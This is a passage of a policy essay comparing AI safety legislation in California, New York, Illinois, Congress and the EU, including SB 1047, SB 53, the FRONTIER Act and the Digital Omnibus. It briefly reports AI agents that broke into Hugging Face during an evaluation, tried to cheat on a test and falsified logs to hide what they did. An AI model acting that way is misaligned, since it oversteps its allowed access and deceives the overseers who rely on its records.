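Kohler (2024), in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic gave it measured support after obtaining some amendments. Among AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who won the Turing Award for their work on deep learning, supported it, and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University opposed it.

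Part of the argument was about things the bill didn't contain. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) compares several common claims with the text. Opponents said, for example, that developers would have to prove that no possible use of a model could cause a catastrophe. Researchers at the California Institute of Technology rightly called such proof virtually impossible, but the bill at that time asked for "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean full or practical certainty.

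The start-up investor Y Combinator promoted the idea that programmers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. The bill required developers to submit safety documents under penalty of perjury. But perjury in California means stating something one knows to be false, so an honest mistake would not have counted.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed that the bill covered all fine-tuning, regardless of cost. Brookings attributes this claim to a misreading of the word "developer". Under the final text, a start-up could spend $9 million fine-tuning someone else's model without taking on a developer's duties. It might still suffer indirectly if large companies stopped releasing models it could build on.

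Li was concerned about open models, which anyone can download and change. She said the shutdown requirement would "shackle open-source development", because a company can't switch off copies that other people hold. An amendment had already limited the requirement to copies "controlled by a developer", but it also included the phrase "a covered model" without that limit. Brookings therefore finds it unclear whether Li misrepresented the bill. Legislators later added the same limit to that phrase.

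The new wording didn't address a stronger version of her concern. In 2024, according to Brookings, a determined person could remove the safeguards from a leading open model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. The bill required developers to consider such changes when they tested a model, so a jury might have decided that releasing a dangerous model openly was careless. Bengio thought some caution was right, because nobody can undo an open release. Openness and safety do conflict here, at least until someone builds safeguards that survive modification.

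Another warning was that companies would leave California. But the bill covered any company doing business in the state, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, so a developer that moved its head office would still have been covered unless it also stopped serving Californian customers.

Some objections were sound. The version of 16 May allowed one company to alter another's model indefinitely while the original developer stayed liable for it. Representative Zoe Lofgren argued that the science of AI safety was too undeveloped to support legal requirements. *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (Kohler and Klaus, 2024) describes a similar objection to the audits, that they would hold developers to best practices that didn't exist. In 2024 nobody had rules for deciding whether an AI laboratory had taken enough care to prevent a biological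 attack, comparable to the rules accountants use to check a company's books. Kohler and Klaus reply that audits could help such standards develop.

### What the amendments gave up

| Subject | Earlier version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Changes by another company | Original developer stays liable | A company that fine-tunes above the thresholds takes on a developer's duties |
| Shutdown | Wording could include models outside the developer's control | Only models the developer controls |
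| False statements | Perjury | Civil liability |
| Standard | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
| Penalties for careless safety practices | Possible before any harm | Only after harm or when a threat is imminent |

The first two amendments barely reduced safety. A developer can't shut down a copy on somebody else's computer, so requiring it would have protected nobody. On these points, the choice between safety and open models was a false dilemma, because better drafting served both. The change on perjury may not have mattered much either, since prosecutors rarely charge it and seldom win.

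Replacing "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" gave developers legal certainty, because courts have applied "reasonable care" for centuries, but the new standard probably demands less of them. Brookings thinks the false claim about proving safety helped bring about this change.

Anthropic requested the change on penalties, which Brookings considers the most significant change. Brookings writes that the attorney general could now sue only once critical harm was imminent or had happened. However, the final text ties only the civil penalties to harm or an imminent threat. It lists injunctions separately, without that condition, so even before anyone got hurt, a court could apparently have ordered a developer to run tests it had skipped.

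### Newsom's veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. He first objected that regulating only the largest models could give people "a false sense of security", because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The bill would have partly addressed this by requiring a state agency to update the computing threshold every year from 2027. But the agency couldn't have changed the $100 million cost threshold, so a dangerous model that cost less would have stayed outside the law.

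Newsom was right about that gap, but it is a reason to extend the bill to small models. In the same sentence he complained that the bill might curtail innovation, and extending it would have burdened the start-ups that its opponents wanted to protect. He was combining two arguments that Hirschman described, that a reform won't work and that it will damage something valuable. Changing the bill to meet one complaint would have strengthened the other.

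He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting. The objection makes sense for harms such as biased hiring, which depend on how an employer uses a system. It is less persuasive for a model that could help design a weapon, because the same model writes shopping lists for one user and answers chemistry questions for another. In reply, thezvi argued that once a company has developed an unsafe system, nobody can enforce rules about how people use it.

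Newsom wanted regulation to be based on "empirical evidence and science", but he offered no estimate of what SB 1047 would cost. His only figure on the industry was that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. As alternatives, he mentioned federal guidance that was still in preparation, risk studies by state agencies, bills he had signed on narrower problems, and further work with the legislature. None of these required frontier developers to test their models for catastrophic risks, so the better law he promised did not yet exist, like design S before it was built.

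Both sides talked about balance. Newsom wrote that regulating such a young technology "will require a delicate balance". Kohler and Klaus, who were more sympathetic to the bill, complained that people had treated it as a "zero-sum tradeoff" and asked for a "complementary balance of innovation and safety". Both sides also argued against a false choice, though neither text uses that phrase. Kohler and Klaus denied that California had to choose between innovation and regulation, and Newsom denied that keeping people safe meant settling for this bill.

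Calling for "balance" suits both sides because they can do it without saying how much of either value anyone should give up. Kohler and Klaus want opponents of regulation to state how likely and severe they expect the harms to be, and supporters to state how much they would burden developers, but the veto message includes neither.

### A bill that asked for less

Newsom kept his promise. In June 2025 a group of experts he had convened published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended a "trust but verify" approach. The following month Wiener expanded another of his bills, SB 53, to follow the report's recommendations, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025). Newsom signed the bill in September. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance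 Frameworks* (2026) sets out the duties that took effect on 1 January 2026.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 calculations and $100 million in computing | Over 10^26 calculations |
| Heaviest duties fall on | Every covered developer | Developers with revenue over $500 million |
| Safety plan | Published, and must meet a standard of reasonable care | Published, with content largely up to the developer |
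| Ban on releasing a model that is too dangerous | Yes | No |
| Shutdown ability | Required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk |
| Highest civil penalty | 10% of training cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 is weaker in nearly every row, although the attorney general can seek a penalty for a missing or false document without waiting for harm. The revenue threshold protects start-ups better than SB 1047 did, but it creates a new gap. A company that had raised a billion dollars but had no revenue could train an extremely powerful model and avoid the heaviest duties.

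SB 53 also leaves out the small models that had worried Newsom, because it keeps the threshold of 10^26 calculations. Either he no longer saw this as reason enough to reject a bill, or he could accept it in a law that demanded less. A spokesperson for Newsom told the news site Mission Local that California had designed SB 53 to be updated as threats changed.

Late amendments weakened the bill further. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and limited some types of reportable incident to those that cause harm. Winshell (2025) argues in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that the remaining protection is largely an illusion.

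Opposition weakened too. Anthropic supported SB 53, and CPO Magazine's *California's Pioneering AI Safety Law Forces Greater Transparency, Establishes Whistleblower Protections* reports that Meta and OpenAI had apparently accepted it. The title of *California's AI law works by staying narrow* suggests that even the free-market Reason Foundation saw merit in it. But The Decoder's *California passes first sweeping AI safety law* reports that leading technology companies and investors still warned of damage to American competitiveness, although large developers already did much of what the law required. If they did, compliance should have cost them little, and the law's main benefit would be to stop them from quietly abandoning those practices when competition intensified.

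### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 depends on companies keeping their own promises. Within six weeks, a watchdog called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, which had reached OpenAI's "high" level of cybersecurity risk, without the safeguards that the company's Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods (Fortune, 2026), but admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous".

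Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, summed up the law as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. On that reading, a company runs less legal risk with a vague plan than with a precise one.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. At a legislative hearing in August, a state official said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Mission Local's *California's first AI-safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) explains that the law covers a limited set of incidents that happen outside an evaluation, and OpenAI had been evaluating its agents. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

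Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack, and he has a good argument from its text. The bill's definition of a safety incident included a model doing things no user had requested and the critical failure of a developer's controls. It made no exception for evaluations. But an incident also had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of a critical harm. OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that agents trying to cheat on a test were nowhere near causing mass deaths or $500 million of damage.

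SB 1047's audits might have made more difference. OpenAI let outside researchers investigate the attack, but it limited them to events over 18 days, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. Under the bill, OpenAI would have had to show an auditor any unredacted documents the audit required. An audit might still have missed the weakness that the agents exploited, so the vetoed bill would not necessarily have prevented the attack. Lofgren and another California Democrat, Ro Khanna, told Mission Local they did not regret opposing the bill, and Khanna still preferred federal regulation.

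*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) makes the best case for starting with a law like SB 53. It describes an "evidence dilemma": acting early risks making bad rules hard to change, while waiting leaves people exposed to serious harm. A law that makes companies disclose what they know can supply the evidence for better rules later. Some contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives incident reports. The plan is sensible, but in the most serious case so far, OpenAI disclosed the evidence voluntarily, not because the law required it. The report says California needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

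There is much less evidence on cost and relocation. During the year, no well-documented case emerged of a frontier developer leaving California because of SB 53, and there is apparently no reliable estimate of compliance costs. Anthropic, which is based in San Francisco, held its record share sale while the law was in force, so the law did not deter its investors. But demand for AI companies' shares was strong enough that it could have hidden a moderate cost.

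### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed its own frontier bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, before Newsom signed SB 53. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that California's bill became law first but had given up safety and liability provisions. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, could ask for amendments before signing. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, suggested that she might use them to bring the two laws closer together, which would help answer complaints about a "patchwork" of state rules.

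Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and New York amended it in 2026. The amendments gave companies more consistent rules by bringing the Act closer to California's law, but that law had fewer safety and liability provisions. The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, so it can't yet provide evidence about costs.

In July 2026 Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which resembles SB 53 but also requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that the bill passed the House unanimously and the Senate almost unanimously. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, endorsed SB 315 as "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country".

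Under SB 1047, the auditor would have checked compliance with the bill's own requirements, including reasonable care to prevent critical harm. An Illinois auditor instead checks whether the developer follows its published safety framework, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. This answers the objection that auditors have no agreed standard, since they can compare the company's conduct with its own document. But it also lets the company write the standard, so a developer with a weak framework could pass every year.

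All three states use a threshold of 10^26 calculations, which may become a problem for smaller companies as computing gets cheaper. Mondaq cites projections that the number of models above it will grow from a handful to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The revenue threshold in California and Illinois will spare small developers the heaviest duties, but those developers will still have to publish reports on their models.

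### Whether the warnings were wrong

Supporters of these laws can point out that California still has its AI industry. That counts against predictions that any state regulation of frontier models would be ruinous, and in particular against the prediction that SB 53 would damage competitiveness. One year is a short test, but little has happened so far to support that prediction.

SB 53 doesn't settle who was right about SB 1047. Some warnings about SB 1047, such as the one about jail for honest mistakes, were already wrong when people made them. Others remain untested. SB 53 doesn't ban companies from releasing dangerous models, so it can't show whether such a ban would have ended open releases. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the most demanding state bills have failed, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do have become law. The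 earlier warnings mostly didn't apply to the successful bills because those bills required less.

The warning that companies will leave is a partial exception, because it depends more on a law's reach than its strictness. Mondaq notes that the laws in California, New York and Illinois apply to any developer whose models are accessible to people in those states. A company therefore gains little by moving its office to Texas. A stricter law could still persuade it to withhold a product from Californians, but SB 53 has given companies little reason to do that. The warning about audits will get a better test from 2028, when Illinois starts requiring developers to pay for them.

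Utah's frontier AI bill, HB 286, died in 2026 after a White House letter called it unfixable. This is an unavoidability claim about drafting, because it implies that no amendment could have made the bill acceptable. By contrast, most objections to SB 1047 named particular provisions, which legislators could rewrite. Listing HB 286's faults could not have shown that it was unfixable, because legislators might have corrected them all. The word makes more sense if the White House objected to any state regulation of frontier AI. In that case, no redrafting could have saved the bill, and the dispute was over who had the power to make the rules.

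## Congress and the fight over overriding state AI laws

Congress can decide who makes AI rules for the whole country, and in 2023 senators began discussing what those rules should be. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, at which 21 witnesses gave 15 hours of testimony. She sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented and grouped passages from the hearings by theme to identify what the speakers assumed about AI. She found three assumptions that industry witnesses often made and senators repeated.

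One assumption is that AI will bring enormous benefits. Altman told the senators that OpenAI's tools might one day help to cure cancer but couldn't do so yet. At the next hearing the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" and left out the qualification. Another assumption is that AI is inevitable. Nvidia's chief scientist and Senator Cory Booker both compared it to a genie that had left its bottle. Blumenthal, who as a senator could help to decide whether there would be a pause, said of one, "I don't think it's going to happen". Leach calls the last assumption "AI nationalism", the belief that American companies' AI promotes American values and that strict rules would be a foreign approach.

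Leach points out that industry witnesses contradicted themselves by describing AI as unstoppable, but also as so fragile that anything beyond light regulation would stall it. A witness could reply that strict rules would stall American AI while the technology advanced elsewhere. That reply depends on the nationalist assumption, since it treats a loss for American companies as a loss for everyone listening.

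Leach coded the testimony alone and didn't count how often each assumption appeared, so her examples can't show how dominant any of them was. She also set out to find ideas that favoured industry, and may have paid less attention to others. Her text says that 10 of the 16 participants came from industry, but her appendix lists 21 witnesses and labels about half of them as industry. The witnesses include Yoshua Bengio, who had signed a letter calling for a six-month pause. The study is good evidence that senators voiced these assumptions, but the senators may have held them before any company testified.

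### The case against fifty sets of rules

Companies soon made the related argument that innovation couldn't survive a different AI law in each state. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Documents for the Record* (2025), from a hearing that May, includes a letter from dozens of start-up founders. They wrote that a 50-state patchwork "will break startups and small companies like ours", and asked Congress to suspend state AI legislation.

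Engine, a group that campaigns for start-ups, estimated that a young start-up has a budget of about $50,000 a month, and that each new or amended state privacy law costs a start-up between $15,000 and $60,000. One such law would use up nine days to five weeks of that budget, and ten could use up three months to a year of it. State AI laws would be a serious burden if they cost as much as privacy laws.

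The founders also cited more than 600 state AI bills proposed in 2025, but most bills fail. CCIA later counted 1,134 bills introduced that year and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, told the same hearing that state laws had "a surprising commonality", with most activity on consumer protection, deepfakes and government use of AI. Democrats on the committee added Bradford's paper on the "false choice" between regulation and innovation to the record.

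People who call state AI laws a "patchwork" are making two complaints, that the laws differ and that they demand too much. A national law as strict as the strictest state's would end the differences but keep the burden, while a very lenient one would end both. People who want lenient rules therefore have a reason to talk about consistency, which is easier to defend in public than leniency.

The House was considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The founders hoped that Congress would write national standards soon after the moratorium began. They were asking people to give up protection now in return for something better later. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

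President Trump kept trying to override state AI laws. In November 2025 he declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (quoted in Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Republicans left a block on state laws out of a defence bill (*Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*), and on 11 December Trump signed Executive Order 14365.

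A president can't repeal a state's law, so the order relied on pressure. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) explains that the order created a task force of government lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court, and cut off part of a federal broadband fund to states whose AI laws were "onerous". Colorado replaced its AI law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and xAI. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new version dropped important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may not have been the reason for the change, but a state can evidently give up a rule before a court decides whether it is legal.

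In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), the White House framework called for protecting children and intellectual property, holding down electricity costs, preventing censorship and teaching people to use AI. The least burdensome standard is no standard at all, so "minimally burdensome" means little until someone specifies how much protection the standard must provide.

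### From a moratorium to the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, made a more substantial offer in June 2026. Their 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years but left them free to regulate how people use AI. In exchange, large frontier developers would have had to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", a term the draft didn't distinguish from preemption.

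Erin Houchin, a Republican supporter of the draft, said the US shouldn't regulate itself "into falling behind China through a patchwork of fifty different state laws", as quoted in MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. In July, introducing the next version, she said "innovation and guardrails are not opposites". The statements are consistent if she objects only to the differences between state laws. Federal audits and reports also cost money, so her position implies that such requirements need not put America behind.

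Critics objected mainly to the power states would lose. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), said the draft turned a minimum standard into a maximum. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports that 104 Democratic state legislators, 98 Republicans and one independent asked Congress to remove the preemption clause. One of the Republicans, Doug Fiefia, who wrote Utah's failed bill, later said that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its preemption would make it do more harm than good.

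Obernolte and Trahan then split up the draft and put its main safety rules in the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which they introduced on 23 July. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes three groups of developers. One is anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, who has to publish a report on it. Another is developers with over $50 million in revenue that have spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years, which also need a public safety framework and a yearly audit. This partly closes the gap that SB 53's revenue threshold leaves.

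The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion, must also hire a licensed verification organisation. It would judge whether their safeguards are adequate "to ensure a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk". A catastrophe here means at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

This test leaves the hardest value choice in the bill to people outside Congress. A model might speed up drug research but carry a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing 50 people, and the summary gives no way to weigh one against the other. A new official in the Commerce Department would write rules for the verifiers, whom developers would hire to apply them. Congress could then claim to have required safety without voting on how much risk is acceptable.

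The bill is stricter than SB 53 in other ways. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, and set penalties of up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only with new findings.

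In return, states could not impose new requirements on developers for audits, incident reports or transparency about catastrophic risks. They could still protect minors, regulate the use of AI and enforce general laws. Some critics of the June draft welcomed this narrower clause.

| Proposal | State laws it would block | Federal safety duties in return |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | AI laws in general, for ten years | None |
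| Draft, June 2026 | Laws on developing AI models, for three years | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Duties on developers in three areas | Yes, with stricter outside checks |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Only laws weaker than the federal one | Yes, with further duties added |

### What a floor would change

On 19 November Trahan published an outline that changed the preemption clause to floor preemption, which overrides only state laws weaker than the federal standard. Her version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

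Under the July bill, a member of Congress who wanted federal audits also had to accept limits on the states. The member could instead vote for a national minimum, or floor, and let California or Illinois go further. But Congress would then no longer be offering companies the single rulebook they wanted in exchange for accepting audits.

How much this would burden developers depends on how state laws differ. Suppose Congress requires incident reports within 72 hours and one state requires them within 48. A developer can comply everywhere by reporting everything within 48 hours, so it has to work slightly faster but doesn't need a second system. The burden is greater when laws differ in kind. If that state also defined an incident differently, the developer would need to check each event against both definitions. A court might also have to decide whether a law with a shorter deadline but a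 narrower definition was "more protective".

Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, made the industry's case at a panel on 1 December. He warned that inconsistent rules would cost small businesses most and could lead some services to leave certain states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). As an example, he cited online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they can keep for that purpose.

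That conflict is real, but it is weak evidence against this floor. The July bill already left laws protecting minors to the states, so even its stronger preemption might not have removed the problem. Small businesses don't train models with more than 10^26 operations, and the state laws most likely to burden them concern the use of AI, which the bill also left to the states. CCIA's estimate of $600 billion in savings isn't strong evidence against the floor either, because it predates the bill and rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. Schruers's argument is a stronger case for the broad moratorium that the Senate rejected.

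Frontier developers reasonably object that a floor lets any state tighten its rules at any time. A company that can't easily make a separate model for each state may have to follow the strictest rule nationwide. California's legislature would then be deciding for Texans, who can't vote for its members.

EPIC's director, Alan Butler, suggested at the same panel that Congress identify the strongest state protections and match them in federal law. Companies would get nearly uniform rules, and people in every state would get strong protection. Since little inconsistency would remain, anyone who opposes this option must object to the strictness of the rules or to leaving states free to add more.

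### Promises to have both

Some members of Congress hope to avoid choosing between safety and speed. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in summer 2026, would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down certain AI systems. According to MeriTalk, developers would also have to report incidents and preserve the records investigators need, and the government's response would depend on how serious an incident was. Lieu, who rules out slowing AI development, said the bill wouldn't dictate how companies build their models or prevent them from building any.

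If it passed, the bill would settle whether developers must be able to stop a system, but not when anyone should stop one. Suppose that shutting down a widely used system for a day costs the public $500 million and would prevent a possible accident costing $20 billion. On average, the shutdown is worth it if the chance of the accident is above 2.5%. But officials would have to estimate that chance within hours, and every false alarm would harm the businesses and hospitals that relied on the system.

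Legislators also disagree about who should control the switch. Lieu's bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The FRONTIER Act gives its emergency power to the Secretary of Commerce. Republican senator John Kennedy proposed a switch that companies would control instead of the government, according to Everett and Gold's *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (2026). A company may know its own system best, but it also loses the most money by turning it off.

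A law that requires a working shutdown switch can't guarantee that the switch will work. A developer can't shut down copies that other people hold, a limit that also applied to SB 1047. Someone also has to notice the danger in time, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified logs to hide what they were doing. Lieu's bill would still be useful, because a switch that works in most incidents is much better than none. But having a switch doesn't mean a developer can safely build AI as fast as it likes.

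The new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus has both goals in its name. Moran leads the group of more than two dozen House members with Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer. Lau and colleagues report that the members want to curb AI's dangers without sacrificing American leadership, help write bills, and advise Congress quickly when an AI system fails. This could give members of both parties better information after an incident. But a caucus is informal and can't pass laws, and this one's stated aims don't include a position on preemption or on what to do when a safety rule would slow a company down. Leaving those questions open probably makes it easier to recruit members who disagree about them.

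Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia avoided the choice in September 2026 by signing the voluntary White House accord. AP reports that it focused on measures such as internal and external safety audits, and left room for later regulation. But the accord can't make a company delay a profitable model when an auditor finds a fault. The FRONTIER Act's audits partly overlap with the accord's, and the act includes fines for companies that break its rules.

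### Money and the new Congress

Groups on both sides have paid to influence these decisions. Leading the Future is an industry-backed super PAC, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if it acts independently of candidates. Its main target for 2026 was Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act and was running for Congress. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* cites a CNBC report that the group planned to spend many millions on advertisements against him. On the other side, AP reports that a group called Irreplaceable launched a campaign in December to halt all frontier AI development, with a budget of at least $1 million. Because these figures are plans and budgets, they don't show which side spent more.

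ARI ran advertisements in Massachusetts in June urging Trahan to oppose "a ban on state AI legislation", according to Roll Call. The draft she released that week would have banned much less, since it would still have let states regulate the use of AI. Her November revision gave ARI most of what it had asked for, but the advertisements may not have been the reason. She had also heard from 203 state legislators, and her party had just won control of Congress.

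Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. They will take control of both chambers in January 2027. Any bill they pass will need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. If every member voted and every Democrat supported the bill, an override would take 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) argues that Trump's veto creates an opening for "light-touch regulation that addresses core concerns without sacrificing AI innovation". This argument combines a claim about politics with a claim about safety. Light rules may be the only ones Trump would sign, but that doesn't mean they would be enough to prevent a disaster. Congress has to plan around the veto, but voters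 can still hold Trump responsible for it because it is his choice.

Senator Bernie Sanders wants much stricter rules. In September, he and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. In December, he told the Senate that it was "insane to continue building" a technology that many leading experts say people can't control.

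If Sanders is right that nobody can control such a system, no light rule could make it safe, and a ban would be the only protection. But he relies on what experts believe now, and a pause might give researchers time to change that. The ban's reach also depends on how the bill defines such a system. According to Crowell & Moring, the criteria include the ability to speed up AI research, to break into secured systems and to keep running when someone tries to shut it down. The ban on release might affect no current product if a system had to meet all the criteria, but it could cover models that companies already sell if one were enough. Supporters of a ban also need to explain what patients and other users would lose while it lasted, and supporters of light rules need to explain which disasters those rules would leave possible.

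Lawmakers still hadn't agreed by 4 December on whether federal rules should override state ones, AP reported. The FRONTIER Act will lapse and need to be reintroduced unless Congress passes it before the new members arrive on 3 January. The new members include Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53, who wants federal safety requirements with independent verification. None of the three speakers at the December panel expected a comprehensive federal law within a year. The delay favours the states because their laws stay in force in the meantime. Fiefia plans to bring his bill back to Utah's legislature.

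## Europe's delay of its AI rules in the name of competitiveness

The European Union (EU) already has a single AI law for all 27 members, which is part of what American companies want from Congress. The AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its duties were to start in stages over the next three years. In July 2026, six days before the main duties on "high-risk" systems were due to start, the EU postponed them by 16 months. The same institutions that had written the rules argued that they were a burden.

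### From trust to burden

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, first presented AI regulation as good for innovation. In its 2020 white paper, it promised "excellence and trust", reasoning that people would use more AI if the law gave them reason to trust it. This amounts to calling the conflict solvable, since it implies that one set of rules can serve both innovation and trust.

Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, later asked Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, to report on the EU's economic prospects. Draghi's *The future of European competitiveness*, published in September 2024, covered many problems, including slow productivity growth, high energy costs and regulation. Tech Policy Press' *Draghi's European Competitiveness Report Key Findings* quotes him as writing that "the EU's regulatory stance towards tech companies hampers innovation".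 He counted around 100 technology laws and over 270 regulators across the EU's member states.

Draghi also said of the EU's privacy and AI laws that "we are killing our companies", according to the Italian news agency ANSA (2024). None of the AI Act's duties applied yet, so any damage from it could only have come from companies preparing for it or investors fearing it. ANSA reports that European developers such as Mistral were looking abroad for the large investments they needed, which fits Bradford's explanation of Europe's lag.

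The Commission turned Draghi's recommendations into a plan it called a "competitiveness compass" (The Brussels Times, *European Commission unveils 'competitiveness compass' in response to Draghi report*). In February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. The dispute was over whether the AI Act was excessive, since hardly anyone defends excessive regulation. Von der Leyen told the same summit that the Act replaced 27 sets of national rules with one, but she also promised to cut red tape.

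Companies had criticized the Act before it was final. In June 2023, more than 150 executives warned in a letter that the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause, but in November the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules.

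### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. It delays requirements on data, documentation, human oversight and reliability for developers of high-risk systems, which include programs that sort job applications and AI that keeps a product such as a medical device safe.

| Rule | Earlier date | New date |
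|---|---|---|
| Duties on high-risk uses, such as hiring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| Duties on high-risk AI in regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | August 2026 | December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | December 2026 |

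The delay will have effects long after 2027, because a high-risk system already on sale when the duties start is exempt unless its design changes significantly. A company that has sold one unit by then can keep selling the same model. If one company launches a hiring program in November 2027 and a rival launches one in January 2028, the first could still sell its program in 2032 without meeting the duties, while the rival would have to meet them from the start. Under the original timetable, both would have had to comply. Many software companies may lose the exemption because they update their products often, but they could dispute which changes are significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

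The Omnibus also relaxed some duties permanently. Companies must now take measures to help their staff understand AI, but they no longer have to ensure that staff understand it well enough. More medium-sized companies get simplified paperwork, and fewer AI components count as safety components. Machinery moves to a separate law, which must include comparable requirements by August 2028. Other changes strengthened the Act, such as giving the EU's AI Office detailed powers to investigate and fine companies that build AI systems on their own general-purpose models.

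The duties on general-purpose models themselves stayed in place, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) explains. Since August 2025, developers of new models have had to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models that took more than 10^25 calculations to train must normally also assess and reduce the most serious risks and report serious incidents. That threshold is a tenth of the one in the American state laws. In August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties, with fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

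### The Commission's two reasons

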